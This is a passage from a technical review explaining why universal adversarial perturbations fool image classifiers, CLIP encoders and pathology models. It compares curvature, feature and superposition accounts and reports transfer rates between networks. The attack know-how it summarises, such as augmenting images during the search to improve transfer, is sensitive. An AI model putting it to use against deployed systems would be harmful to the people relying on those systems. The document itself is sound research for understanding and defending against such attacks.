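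| Pictures sharing one perturbation | Accuracy on clean pictures | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

The decline is uneven, but sharing a perturbation between just two pictures lowers accuracy by 17 points. Dividing the budget between two pictures does not seem to explain this drop, since image-specific perturbations with half the budget gave 76.6 per cent, slightly more than with the full budget. When the pictures used to make a universal perturbation were similar, all coming from one narrow class such as a single breed of dog, accuracy rose only from 23.2 to 27.1 per cent.

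Recognisable shapes became obvious only when about 64 or more pictures shared a perturbation. Most of the useful signal had already gone by then, so the shapes can't have caused that loss.

Lack of variety is another possible reason for the low accuracy. Universal perturbations for one target look much alike, so the new network may learn to detect one particular faint bird's head, which would not help it much in recognizing real birds. With image-specific perturbations, it trains on thousands of different patterns. Park and colleagues found that using more universal perturbations, or trying to make them more varied, helped only slightly. But the perturbations mostly remained similar, so this result does not fully rule out the explanation.

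Universal perturbations also transferred less well. Park and colleagues took perturbed images that had fooled the original ResNet-18 and ran them through a second ResNet-18, trained from different starting weights, and a VGG16. On both networks and for every class, image-specific perturbations produced the target label more often than universal ones did. Ilyas and colleagues had argued that perturbations transfer because different networks learn similar non-robust features. If so, universal perturbations use fewer of these shared features. This test was stricter than the 2017 transfer test because it counted only images classified as the target label, while the earlier test counted any change of label.

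Crawford and colleagues provide further evidence that perturbations that transfer between networks tend to be the ones that carry learnable signal. They made image-specific perturbations that fooled one network but changed the predictions of four others, which differed only in their starting weights, as little as possible. A network trained on relabelled pictures with these perturbations reached only 11.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, barely above chance. They call such perturbations adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular network. The bugs were also fragile, as only 3.9 per cent of the perturbed pictures kept the target label after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, compared with 95.1 per cent for ordinary image-specific attacks.

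Universal perturbations are probably not bugs of this kind, because they still work when shifted or added to thousands of different photographs. But a network also learns little from them. A pattern can apparently trigger a class reliably without containing much of what distinguishes that class in ordinary pictures.

### Could robust features explain the remaining signal?

A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature, but it can nudge one towards the target class. A new network might learn from many such nudges, a problem known as robust feature leakage. Universal perturbations gave an accuracy of only 23 to 27 per cent, so leakage could account for much of that accuracy.

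Park and colleagues tested this with the ℓ∞ perturbations. When they gave each class a fixed wrong target, so that robust features would lead to the wrong class, accuracy fell from 26.5 to 19.1 per cent but stayed above chance. They also trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures, using features from networks that had learned the ten classes. Its accuracy was 35.0 per cent with features from another ordinary ResNet-18, 26.4 with those from a VGG16, and 22.3 with those from an adversarially trained network. The last two figures are close, so leakage may well be substantial. If so, the non-robust signal in universal perturbations is even weaker than it appears from the main result.

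Another experiment suggests that leakage is not the main reason the attack works. Park and colleagues made a "bird" perturbation on an ordinary network and gradually strengthened it. Ordinary networks gave the label "bird" increasingly often, while an adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength they tried. The adversarially trained network did respond to a universal perturbation that was computed on it and had five times the usual length. The faint bird's head may therefore be a non-robust feature that happens to be visible to people.

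### Recognisable to whom?

Image-specific perturbations look noisier than universal ones, but they can also contain recognisable objects. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged untargeted perturbations of the same picture over 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the picture for each network. Much of the noise cancelled out, and a recognisable object appeared. For one attack, people who saw only the averaged perturbations chose the correct class from a list of 20 in 80.7 per cent of cases.

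The object in the perturbation was the one already in the photograph, with its contrast reversed, so adding the perturbation weakened the original. A universal perturbation can't work this way on most pictures, because it would need a different shape for each. Location also mattered more in these experiments. Menn and colleagues changed every affected pixel value by about 5 units, either only on the object or only in the background. Perturbing the object reduced average accuracy on four other networks from 81.8 per cent to between 32 and 37 per cent, while perturbing the larger background reduced it only to between 61 and 69 per cent. There is decent evidence, then, that perturbing the object causes most of the drop in accuracy in image-specific attacks.

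The full averaged perturbations transferred very well, reducing accuracy on the same four networks to 13.2 per cent for one attack. Perturbations with recognisable content can evidently transfer well, so that content can't by itself explain why Park and colleagues' universal perturbations transferred poorly.

People may also recognise something different from what the network responds to. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, the universal perturbations that resembled buildings looked clearer as the attacks became more successful. Yet a CLIP model labelled 99.2 per cent of perturbed CIFAR-100 pictures "ray", the fish, although CIFAR-100 has classes for castles, houses and skyscrapers. On a dataset of scenes, the most common label was "cheese factory". A patch could therefore look like the target class and be effective even if the network doesn't use the shape that people see.

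This matters for the patch experiment because Park and colleagues judged the patches by eye. A better test would have people name the class of each patch without knowing the target or the success rate, then compare their answers with the success rates. The study was also limited to targeted attacks, small convolutional networks and ten classes. Park and colleagues expect untargeted universal perturbations to behave similarly because these usually send most pictures to one label, but some methods produce perturbations that don't. For the full set of ImageNet classes, they showed only perturbations they had picked for clarity.

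Nobody seems to have repeated the patch, shift and relabelling tests on vision transformers, but Benz and colleagues computed untargeted universal perturbations for them, with a budget of 10 units. Two transformers mislabelled 93.9 and 84.8 per cent of the perturbed pictures, compared with 93.7 and 91.9 per cent for two ordinary ResNets. The transformers' perturbations had a visible grid of tiles, because these networks cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A shift of 16 pixels would keep the tiles aligned with those squares, while a shift of eight would not. If the alignment matters, the success rate should fall and recover as the pattern moves, which we would not expect if the network were recognising a shape wherever it appears.

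## Why does one direction work for most images?

In the geometric account of universal perturbations, an image is a point in a space with one axis for every pixel value, and a perturbation is a step from that point. A universal perturbation is the same step taken from thousands of different points. The account is an attempt to explain why most of these steps change the classifier's label, and it does not refer to salient regions or pixel statistics.

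### Distance and direction

Two classes have equal logits at the decision boundary between them. Let *r*(*x*) be the shortest step from an image *x* to this boundary. The step meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction is normal to the boundary at that point. Its length is the image's distance from the boundary.

If the boundary is flat, a step *v* crosses it when the part of *v* along the normal is longer than that distance:

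$$\|v\|_2\cos\theta>\|r(x)\|_2$$

Here θ is the angle between *v* and the normal. If an image is 80 units from the boundary and the perturbation has a length of 2,000, a cosine just above 80/2,000, or 0.04, is enough to change the label. The perturbation can therefore be nearly 88 degrees from the normal, which is almost perpendicular. A distance of 80 is realistic, since Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, report an average length of 64 for DeepFool's image-specific perturbations on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network.

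Even a cosine of 0.04 is far larger than expected by chance. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, with any given normal. A random step of 2,000 therefore moves the image only about 5 units towards or away from the boundary, which is why noise of the same size changes so few labels.

Every image has its own normal, so a single direction has to compromise among them. Suppose the normals of *n* images were at right angles to one another. The best compromise would be their sum, which has a cosine of 1/√*n* with each. That cosine is 0.04 for 625 images and 0.01 for 10,000, at which point a step of 2,000 would move each image only 20 units along its normal. On new images, this direction would do no better than noise. Since universal perturbations do work on new images, either the normals of different images must be related or the boundaries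 must not be flat.

### Do images share their normals?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested for related normals in their original paper. They computed *r*(*x*) for many validation images on CaffeNet, scaled each one to length 1, and stacked them as the columns of a matrix:

$$N=\left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\;\cdots\;\frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right]$$

The singular values of this matrix measure how widely the normals spread across directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie along one line, so only one singular value is nonzero. The singular values fall slowly when the columns are random, but CaffeNet's fell quickly, so a few directions account for most of what the normals have in common.

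They then drew a random vector from the space spanned by the leading 100 singular vectors and tested it on images that had played no part in the calculation. The table puts its fooling rate beside the two from the earlier comparison with random noise, all at a length of 2,000:

| Vector | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Random, from the whole space | 10% |
| Random, from the leading 100 directions | 38% |
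| Computed by the 2017 procedure | 85% |

The 38 per cent is roughly what we would expect if the boundaries were flat. In 100 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of 0.1 with a given direction. If an image's normal lay entirely within those dimensions, a step of 2,000 would move the image about 200 units along it, well over the 80 it needs to cross the boundary. But the step would move away from the boundary as often as towards it, so if each image had only one flat boundary nearby, a random vector could fool at most half of the images on average.

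Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the gap between 38 and 85 per cent arises because their procedure picks a specific direction in the shared space instead of a random one. On flat boundaries, this would work if most normals pointed to the same side of the chosen direction.

### When the boundary bends

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned these observations into two theorems. Both express the perturbation's length as a multiple of the image's distance from the decision boundary.

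The theorem for flat boundaries assumes that a space of *m* dimensions contains nearly all of every normal, meaning that each normal keeps at least 1 − ξ of its length when projected onto that space. There is then a vector *v* with

$$\|v\|_2\le\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\xi)}$$

such that adding or subtracting *v* changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. Here *e* is about 2.718. With *m* = 100, ξ = 0 and δ = 0.2, the limit is about 82 times the distance to the boundary, or 6,600 units for an image 80 units away. That is far below the 31,000 or so that random noise would need, but more than three times the usual budget. For deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add, *m* is typically larger than the number of classes, which makes the limit larger still. The theorem also lets the attacker add *v* to some images and subtract it from others, whereas a universal perturbation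 has to work with one sign. They concluded that the flat model explains the vulnerability of deep networks only in part.

Their other theorem relies on curvature. A step at right angles to the normal never crosses a flat boundary, but it can cross one that curves around the image like the inside of a bowl. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius *R* in the plane of the normal and the step, and the image lies inside it at a distance *r* from the edge. By Pythagoras, a sideways step crosses the circle after √(2*Rr* − *r*²). With *r* = 80 and *R* = 25,000, that is just under 2,000 units. The radius is more than 300 times the distance to the boundary, so even a very slight curve is enough. The opposite step also crosses the boundary, so the sign of the step doesn't matter.

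A boundary that bends around the image in this way has positive curvature. The theorem assumes that the images share a space of *m* dimensions in which the boundary near almost every image has a curvature of at least κ along most directions. If β is the largest share of directions that can fail this condition for an image, there is a single vector with

$$\|v\|_2\le\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

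that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the images. The term 1/√κ corresponds to the sideways step. The other term allows for the part of a random vector that may point away from the boundary, and it shrinks as *m* grows. The theorem assumes nothing about the normals. Its proof shows that random vectors from the shared space work on average, so it also provides a recipe for making universal perturbations.

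Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the method on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the second derivatives there, which measure how the boundary bends. They averaged these and kept the directions with the greatest curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the curvature in the space spanned by these directions was also clearly positive on average, as long as they kept only a few dimensions.

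They then drew random vectors from the space, each a fifth as long as ordinary noise must be to fool most images. These fooled LeNet on nearly 85 per cent of validation images, about the same rate as the original procedure reached with at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the shared space of normals did worse. The 85 per cent rate is also well above the 50 per cent limit for random vectors in the simplest flat model. This is the best evidence that curvature matters, though it comes from one small network.

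Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted CaffeNet's decision boundary near some ImageNet images. The boundary bent sharply near those images along a perturbation from the original procedure, but was nearly flat along random directions. That procedure has no term for curvature, so it must have found these directions by searching for label changes.

A shared space with many usable directions would also explain why retraining helped so little in the original paper, since training against ten perturbations would leave many other directions usable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images to which they had added one of ten universal perturbations. A new perturbation, computed for the retrained network, still fooled it on 76.2 per cent of images, compared with 93.7 per cent before. When they repeated the whole process, the rate was 80.0 per cent.

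### Measuring the curvature again

Jetley and colleagues point out that ReLU networks, the usual kind, have boundaries made of flat pieces. The curvature at any point is therefore zero or undefined. The studies above estimated curvature from how gradients change over short distances, so they in effect measured a smoothed version of the boundary.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, avoided this problem by training networks with smooth units. They also derived a new formula for the curvature, since some earlier formulas omitted a division by the length of the gradient. That omission changes the size of the calculated curvature at a point, but not its sign.

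Paiton and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 agree with the curvature account in one respect, which is that the boundary curved far more along adversarial directions than along random ones. But every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative curvatures, and for normally trained networks the average tended to be negative, even within the directions in which an image was most vulnerable. So an image can be close to the boundary in one direction without the boundary bending around it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires positive curvature only in a few directions that many images share. Paiton and colleagues chose directions separately for each image and did not look for shared ones.

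They also measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each image, they found the closest boundary, then the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of 0.25 along the first direction changed the label of nearly every image, and a step of the same size along the tenth changed the label of about nine in ten. Most images are vulnerable in many directions, which makes it easier for thousands of them to share one.

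### Directions that a layer amplifies

Shared directions also appear in calculations that use no boundaries at all. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the pattern that most disturbs a hidden layer. If $f_i(x)$ is the output of layer *i*, then for a small perturbation *v*

$$f_i(x+v)-f_i(x)\approx J_i(x)\,v$$

where the Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. They chose a batch of images and searched for the one *v* that maximises

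$$\sum_j\|J_i(x_j)\,v\|_q^q\qquad\text{with}\qquad\|v\|_p=L$$

If *p* and *q* are both 2, the solution is the leading singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, the direction that the layer stretches most over the whole batch. Khrulkov and Oseledets mainly used *p* = ∞, which gives the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, and *q* = 10.

With 64 images and a budget of 10 units, the best layer tested gave a fooling rate of 60 per cent on VGG-19, 52 per cent on VGG-16 and 44 per cent on ResNet50. Sixteen images gave 56 per cent on VGG-19, while the original procedure reached about 20 per cent with 128 images. If so few images are enough, the direction that the layer stretches most must be nearly the same for most photographs.

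Layers near the input tended to work best, and their patterns looked like edges. This fits Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that a stack of convolutional layers amplifies certain waves most, whatever the image. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also notes that early layers typically detect edges and textures, which all image collections contain.

However, the amount a layer stretches a pattern is a poor predictor of the fooling rate. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value of 6,283 and a fooling rate of 50 per cent, while another had values of 1,166 and 52 per cent. A large disturbance in an early layer does not necessarily push the logits towards any particular class. The method therefore helps explain why one pattern disturbs most images, but not why so many of them get the same label.

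### Directions that define a class

Jetley and colleagues connected the shared directions to particular classes. For "frog", for example, they moved CIFAR-10 images of other classes to the boundary with "frog" and found the directions in which that boundary curved most on average. They then added increasing amounts of one such direction to many test images and recorded the "frog" logit.

The curves for different pictures had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score of a class *c* is therefore approximately a sum of two separate parts:

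$$F_c(x)\approx G(x_d)+H(x_\perp)$$

Here $x_d$ is how much of the direction *d* the image contains, and $x_\perp$ is everything else. Adding more of *d* changes only *G*, so it has much the same effect on a deer as on a truck. In one example, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes made the classifier label a deer as a frog. This would also explain dominant labels, because a direction that raises one class's score will send most images to that class.

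Adding and subtracting the pattern usually had similar effects, as we would expect if the boundary bends around the image. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign because contrast varies in nature. For example, a bird against a blue sky may be black or white.

To test whether networks use the most curved directions to classify ordinary pictures, Jetley and colleagues removed everything else from the pictures. In many cases, relatively few of these directions were enough for the networks to classify the pictures nearly as well as before. The flattest directions were of little use. DeepFool's perturbations, one-step attacks and universal perturbations were all concentrated in the directions most useful for classification. Jetley and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable in the same directions that they use to classify.

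If they are right, removing the vulnerable directions should reduce accuracy. They shrank pictures from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57.8 to 48.1 per cent. The fooling rate of image-specific perturbations fell from 100 to 41.7 per cent, but rose to 88.3 per cent when the perturbations were made ten times as large, though they were still small compared with the pictures.

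Gradient saliency maps were concentrated in the same directions, but this does not necessarily support the salient-region explanation. The normal to a boundary is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and a saliency map discards the gradient's sign. Two perturbations can be equally strong in the same bright region and push the score in opposite directions, so a perturbation's effect depends on how its signs match the gradient's as well as on where it is strong.

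There is also a mathematical result that derives a shared direction from the data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on points in *k* clusters, each labelled +1 or −1. The cluster centres $\mu^{(j)}$ have length √*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, and are nearly at right angles to one another. Under these conditions, training leads to networks that classify new points well but that a small step in one direction can fool on nearly every point:

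$$z=\eta\sum_{j=1}^{k}y^{(j)}\mu^{(j)},\qquad \|z\|_2=O\!\left(\sqrt{d/k}\right)$$

The number η sets the length of *z*, and the bound holds when neither label is rare. The attacker subtracts *z* from points labelled +1 and adds it to points labelled −1. With *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 25, each centre has a length of 100. A linear score whose weights are the signed sum of the centres divided by *d* is about 1 or −1 at each centre, but a step of only 20 along *z* brings it to zero. This short step is enough because it moves the point a little along every cluster's direction, and the score adds up these small changes.

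Frei and colleagues also proved that the same data allow a robust network, which an attacker could fool only with changes comparable in size to the distances between clusters. The weakness is therefore not inevitable given the data, but results from what the network learns in training. Photographs are much more complicated than these clusters, but at least in this setting, the shared direction consists of the features that distinguish the classes.

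### Can an attacker ignore the boundaries?

Zhang and colleagues contrast their feature explanation with the curvature account because theirs does not rely on the shape of the boundaries. Perturbations computed on unrelated pictures work nearly as well as those computed on ImageNet, even though computing them uses no information about the boundaries near the attacked images. One might object that if curvature were the explanation, the attacker should need that information.

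This shows that an attacker doesn't have to measure curvature, but it doesn't refute the curvature account. Under the theorem, shared positive curvature is sufficient for a universal perturbation to exist, but an attacker may find one without using curvature, and other kinds of boundary may also allow one. The curvature account also predicts that information about some images will be useful for others. The CaffeNet and LeNet experiments likewise used different images for testing than for finding the shared space. MS-COCO pictures are photographs, so the boundaries near them may well bend in the same directions as those near ImageNet pictures.

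The failure of the "sea lion" patterns computed on white images and noise also fits this account, if photographs share boundary directions that blank images and noise lack. The choice of photo dataset sometimes matters too. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists untargeted perturbations computed by the same method on two datasets. On ResNet152, the one from ImageNet had a fooling rate of 90.1 per cent and the one from MS-COCO 79.9 per cent. On VGG16 the difference was only about two percentage points.

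The objection has more force against the stronger claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that curvature is the governing factor. Flat boundaries could explain the fooling if most of their normals had a cosine above 0.04 with the perturbation and pointed to the same side. A targeted perturbation might work that way, because it raises the same logit on every image. One could check this by computing the normal for each fooled image and counting how many meet both conditions. Curvature, or a boundary other than the nearest one, would have to explain the rest.

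### Features and geometry

The geometric and feature accounts mostly describe the same fact in different terms. A label changes exactly when the image crosses a decision boundary, so any successful perturbation has a geometric description. If a pattern raises the "sea lion" logit on nearly every photograph, the boundary with "sea lion" lies in that direction from nearly every photograph. One can call this direction either a feature or a shared weakness of the boundaries. Jetley and colleagues' work belongs to both accounts.

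Geometry explains how such a faint pattern can override a photograph's content, which the feature account did not. A universal perturbation has about 4 per cent of the length of a typical ImageNet picture, but it is 25 times as long as the distance to a boundary 80 units away. The distance to the boundary is the more relevant comparison. Because the perturbation is so much longer than that distance, it can carry most images across the boundary even if its direction is poorly aligned with each image's shortest path there.

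When a universal perturbation is added to an image, the resulting logits resemble those of the perturbation by itself, which is not true of image-specific perturbations. The feature account predicts this resemblance, but geometry alone does not, because crossing a boundary requires only that one logit overtake another, whatever the other 998 are. However, the white-background pattern showed that a recognisable feature is not enough unless it also points across the boundaries near real pictures.

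## Why does one perturbation fool several networks?

A universal perturbation computed on one network usually fools other networks too, though less often. This transfer is not guaranteed, because the other networks' decision boundaries may lie in different directions. The explanations differ on which networks the same perturbation should fool.

### How far universal perturbations transfer

The first measurements are now history, since both networks and attacks have changed, but they still make a useful table. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation on each of six networks, with the ℓ∞ budget of 10, and tested it on all six. Each row is one perturbation, and the columns show how often it fooled each network:

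| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
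| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

On average, a perturbation had a fooling rate of 84 per cent on the network it was computed on and 52 per cent on the others. The lowest rate, for a perturbation computed on GoogLeNet and tested on VGG-16, was 39.2 per cent, still far above the rate for random noise.

Recent work has turned to CLIP, which classifies a picture by finding the class name that matches it best. *X-Transfer Attacks* tested single perturbations of up to 12 units on nine CLIP image encoders and eight collections of pictures. None of the nine encoders had helped to compute the perturbations. The table shows the share of correct answers lost, so a fall in accuracy from 80 to 20 per cent would count as 75 per cent:

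| Encoders available to the attacker | Average of eight collections | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 72.7% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 86.6% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 86.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 87.6% |

The perturbation from the largest pool also lowered the quality score for captions of MS-COCO photographs by 29 to 64 per cent on four models that describe pictures. This transfer is less surprising because such models commonly process pictures with a CLIP-like encoder. The effect varied a lot, and on one of the four, MiniGPT-4, the perturbation reduced accuracy on one set of questions about pictures by only 4 per cent.

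Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, attacked ordinary classifiers using a single CLIP model as the surrogate, the network on which an attacker computes the perturbation. Their perturbations were targeted, and across four collections they tested 85 networks. For ImageNet the target was "hen", and the pictures used to compute the perturbation came from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. They also tried two other surrogates trained to relate pictures to text, SigLIP and ImageBind. These are the targeted success rates on ImageNet:

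| Network family | CLIP | SigLIP | ImageBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.2% | 49.8% | 70.2% |
| VGG | 65.8% | 62.5% | 76.3% |
| MobileNet | 85.1% | 70.9% | 88.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4% | 46.7% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet | 80.1% | 69.5% | 76.7% |
| ViT | 63.4% | 14.7% | 39.4% |
| Swin | 40.8% | 46.2% | 44.3% |

The perturbation budget was 32 units, more than three times the usual, and volunteers in a small study could mostly see the pattern. On CIFAR-10, halving the budget to 16 units lowered the success rate from 96.3 to 71.1 per cent.

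The transfer also depended on Xu and colleagues randomly rotating, resizing, shifting, flipping and partly covering the perturbed pictures while they computed the perturbation. Without these changes, the success rate on ImageNet fell to between 0.4 and 11.5 per cent for the four families they checked. Evidently, a perturbation can fool its surrogate through details that other networks don't share.

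*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied large vision transformers that turn pictures of tissue into features for a simple classifier. One pattern, with a budget of 20 units, reduced accuracy on unseen pictures from about 97 to 12.27 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing among the nine tissue classes. But this result was for UNI2-h, the model used to compute the pattern. It shows that the pattern works on most images, but doesn't measure whether it transfers to other networks.

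The same pattern did less damage to other models. Virchow2's accuracy fell from 97.2 to 25.5 per cent, and Prov-Gigapath's fell from 96.4 to 48.7 per cent. On another collection, the pattern also reduced the accuracy of two convolutional networks, one from 92.8 to 46.9 per cent and the other from 83.1 to 20.0 per cent.

Wang and colleagues found that strengthening a pattern against the model used to compute it could make it transfer worse. Larger steps during the search kept strengthening the attack on that model, UNI2-h, but the damage to other models peaked at a medium step size and then declined. Computing the pattern on more models spread the damage more evenly but reduced the damage to each model used. So a method that fools one network on more images may not be better at fooling several.

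### Pixel statistics and transfer

If universal perturbations worked by giving images abnormal pixel statistics, the network used to compute them should hardly matter. Some networks might tolerate abnormal images better than others, but if one perturbation is more harmful than another on one network, it should be more harmful on every network.

In the 2017 table, each perturbation worked best on the network it was computed for. The VGG-F perturbation fooled VGG-F on 93.7 per cent of images, against 64.0 per cent for the VGG-19 perturbation. On VGG-19, the VGG-F perturbation fooled 42.1 per cent and the VGG-19 perturbation 77.8 per cent. Both networks were given the same perturbed images, so no single measure of how abnormal those images are can explain both rankings. Each network may be sensitive to a different statistic, but then the explanation depends mostly on what the network has learned.

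Pixel statistics could still explain the part of the damage that all networks share. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that untargeted attacks with a budget of 16 units may succeed on other networks merely because they distort the picture. They recommend targeted attacks with a budget of 4 units, tested on pictures that every network labels correctly before the attack. By these standards, the 2017 table is weak evidence that the networks share a vulnerability, because the attacks had a budget of 10 units and any change of label counted as a success.

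Despite its large perturbation budget, the "hen" experiment is better in one respect, because general damage to the picture can't explain its result. Such damage might produce various wrong labels, but it would not make networks from seven different families output "hen" from 1,000 classes. CLIP and these classifiers must respond to something in the pattern in much the same way.

### Similar maps or similar features?

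The salient-region explanation predicts that the same perturbation should fool networks with similar attribution maps. Chen and colleagues' Attack on Attention improved transfer, though not mainly by relocating attention. The prediction seems untested for universal perturbations. A test would measure how much two networks' maps overlap on each clean photograph and check whether high overlap predicts that the same perturbation fools both.

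The closest test of the prediction used image-specific attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped how sensitive different systems are to adversarial changes. The maps had almost no similarity between ordinary networks but were positively related among adversarially trained ones, and transfer followed the same pattern. This fits the prediction, but a sensitivity map doesn't show what drove a decision. The result also fits the feature explanation, because two networks that have learned the same features should be sensitive to the same changes.

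The pathology study also maps how the model's summary of the whole image compares with its representation of each small part. These maps highlighted relevant tissue before the attack and became scattered afterwards. However, the attack was designed to change that summary, so any map built from it would probably change too.

When Wang and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the model's attention layers while computing the perturbation, the attack transferred better to other models but became weaker on the model it was computed on. They suggest that without this step the perturbation exploits attention patterns specific to one model. Attention layers are not attribution maps, but the result does not support the idea that transfer relies on attention patterns the models share.

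If the feature explanation is right, perturbations should transfer better between networks that have learned more similar features. Some networks are easier to fool than others, so a fair check has to allow for that. Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the success rate of a transferred attack by that of an attack computed on the target network itself. For the 2017 table, this ratio is 94 per cent in both directions between VGG-16 and VGG-19, and 77 and 79 per cent between VGG-F and CaffeNet, which both closely resemble AlexNet. None of the other 26 combinations exceeds 76 per cent, and the lowest is 47.

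*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise found much stronger transfer within the ResNet family than across architectures. But a shared architecture is only a rough indicator of shared features. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found weak transfer between networks with the same architecture when only one was adversarially trained, and stronger transfer between adversarially trained networks with different architectures.

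A direct test would compare the networks' features. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) proposes using centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this. For two networks shown the same pictures, CKA records how similar each network's activations are for every pair of pictures. A score near 1 means that both networks group the pictures in the same way, even if they use different units to do so.

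Similarity scores can't fully explain transfer, though, because a score is the same in both directions and transfer often isn't. VGG-16's perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 56.5 per cent of images, while GoogLeNet's fooled VGG-16 on only 39.2 per cent, although each fooled its own network on about 78 per cent. *X-Transfer Attacks* found a similar imbalance between architectures. Perturbations from vision transformers could transfer to convolutional networks, but transferred poorly in the other direction. This may be because some networks have easily exploited features of their own, so a perturbation computed on them relies less on features that other networks also use.

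Training data seem to influence which features these are. Perturbations computed on CLIP encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures looked like such pictures. The training method may matter less. Xu and colleagues' perturbations transferred from CLIP, which was trained on captions, to classifiers trained on labels. An earlier method's perturbation, computed on GoogLeNet, also turned 42.0 per cent of the nine CLIP encoders' correct answers into wrong ones, not far below the 48.4 per cent for a perturbation from a single CLIP encoder. These results seem to count against a possibility that *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* raises, that non-robust features don't carry over between networks trained with and without labels.

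### How interference could move a class score

Two recent papers propose superposition as a mechanism for shared weaknesses. A network often has to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another in a 512-dimensional space, so some of the class directions must overlap.

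Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the layer's activity *h* as a sum of feature directions $v_i$ of length 1, each multiplied by its strength $a_i$. Reading feature *j* then gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is the interference from other features. Suppose the direction for "sea lion" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for each of 100 other features. If an ordinary photograph contains three of these features at a strength of 1, they add 0.3 to the sea lion reading. If an attacker raises all 100 by 0.05, they add another 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many small changes to pixels add up in the same way.

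To test the idea, Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on artificial data. Each input contained several amounts of evidence for each class, and the correct label was the class with the largest total. The network had to squeeze the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. If the matrix $W_e$ maps the input to this layer and $w_c$ is the direction from which the network reads class *c*, the most efficient small change for moving an input from class *j* to class *k* is

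$$\delta\propto W_e^{\mathsf T}(w_k-w_j)$$

The attacks that PGD found had cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction, compared with zero for random directions. Such close agreement was almost guaranteed, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows gradients. An attack that uses no gradients is a more independent test, and in the largest network its cosine with this direction was 0.55.

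Superposition, or overlapping directions, was enough to make these networks vulnerable. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, which removed the superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 per cent to 11.1 per cent as the number of classes rose from two to eight.

The predicted change depends on the two classes, not on the particular input. In a linear network, one change would therefore push every "dog" image towards "sea lion" equally. This suggests how the theory could extend to universal perturbations, but Stevinson and colleagues tested only image-specific attacks.

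### Does transfer follow feature geometry?

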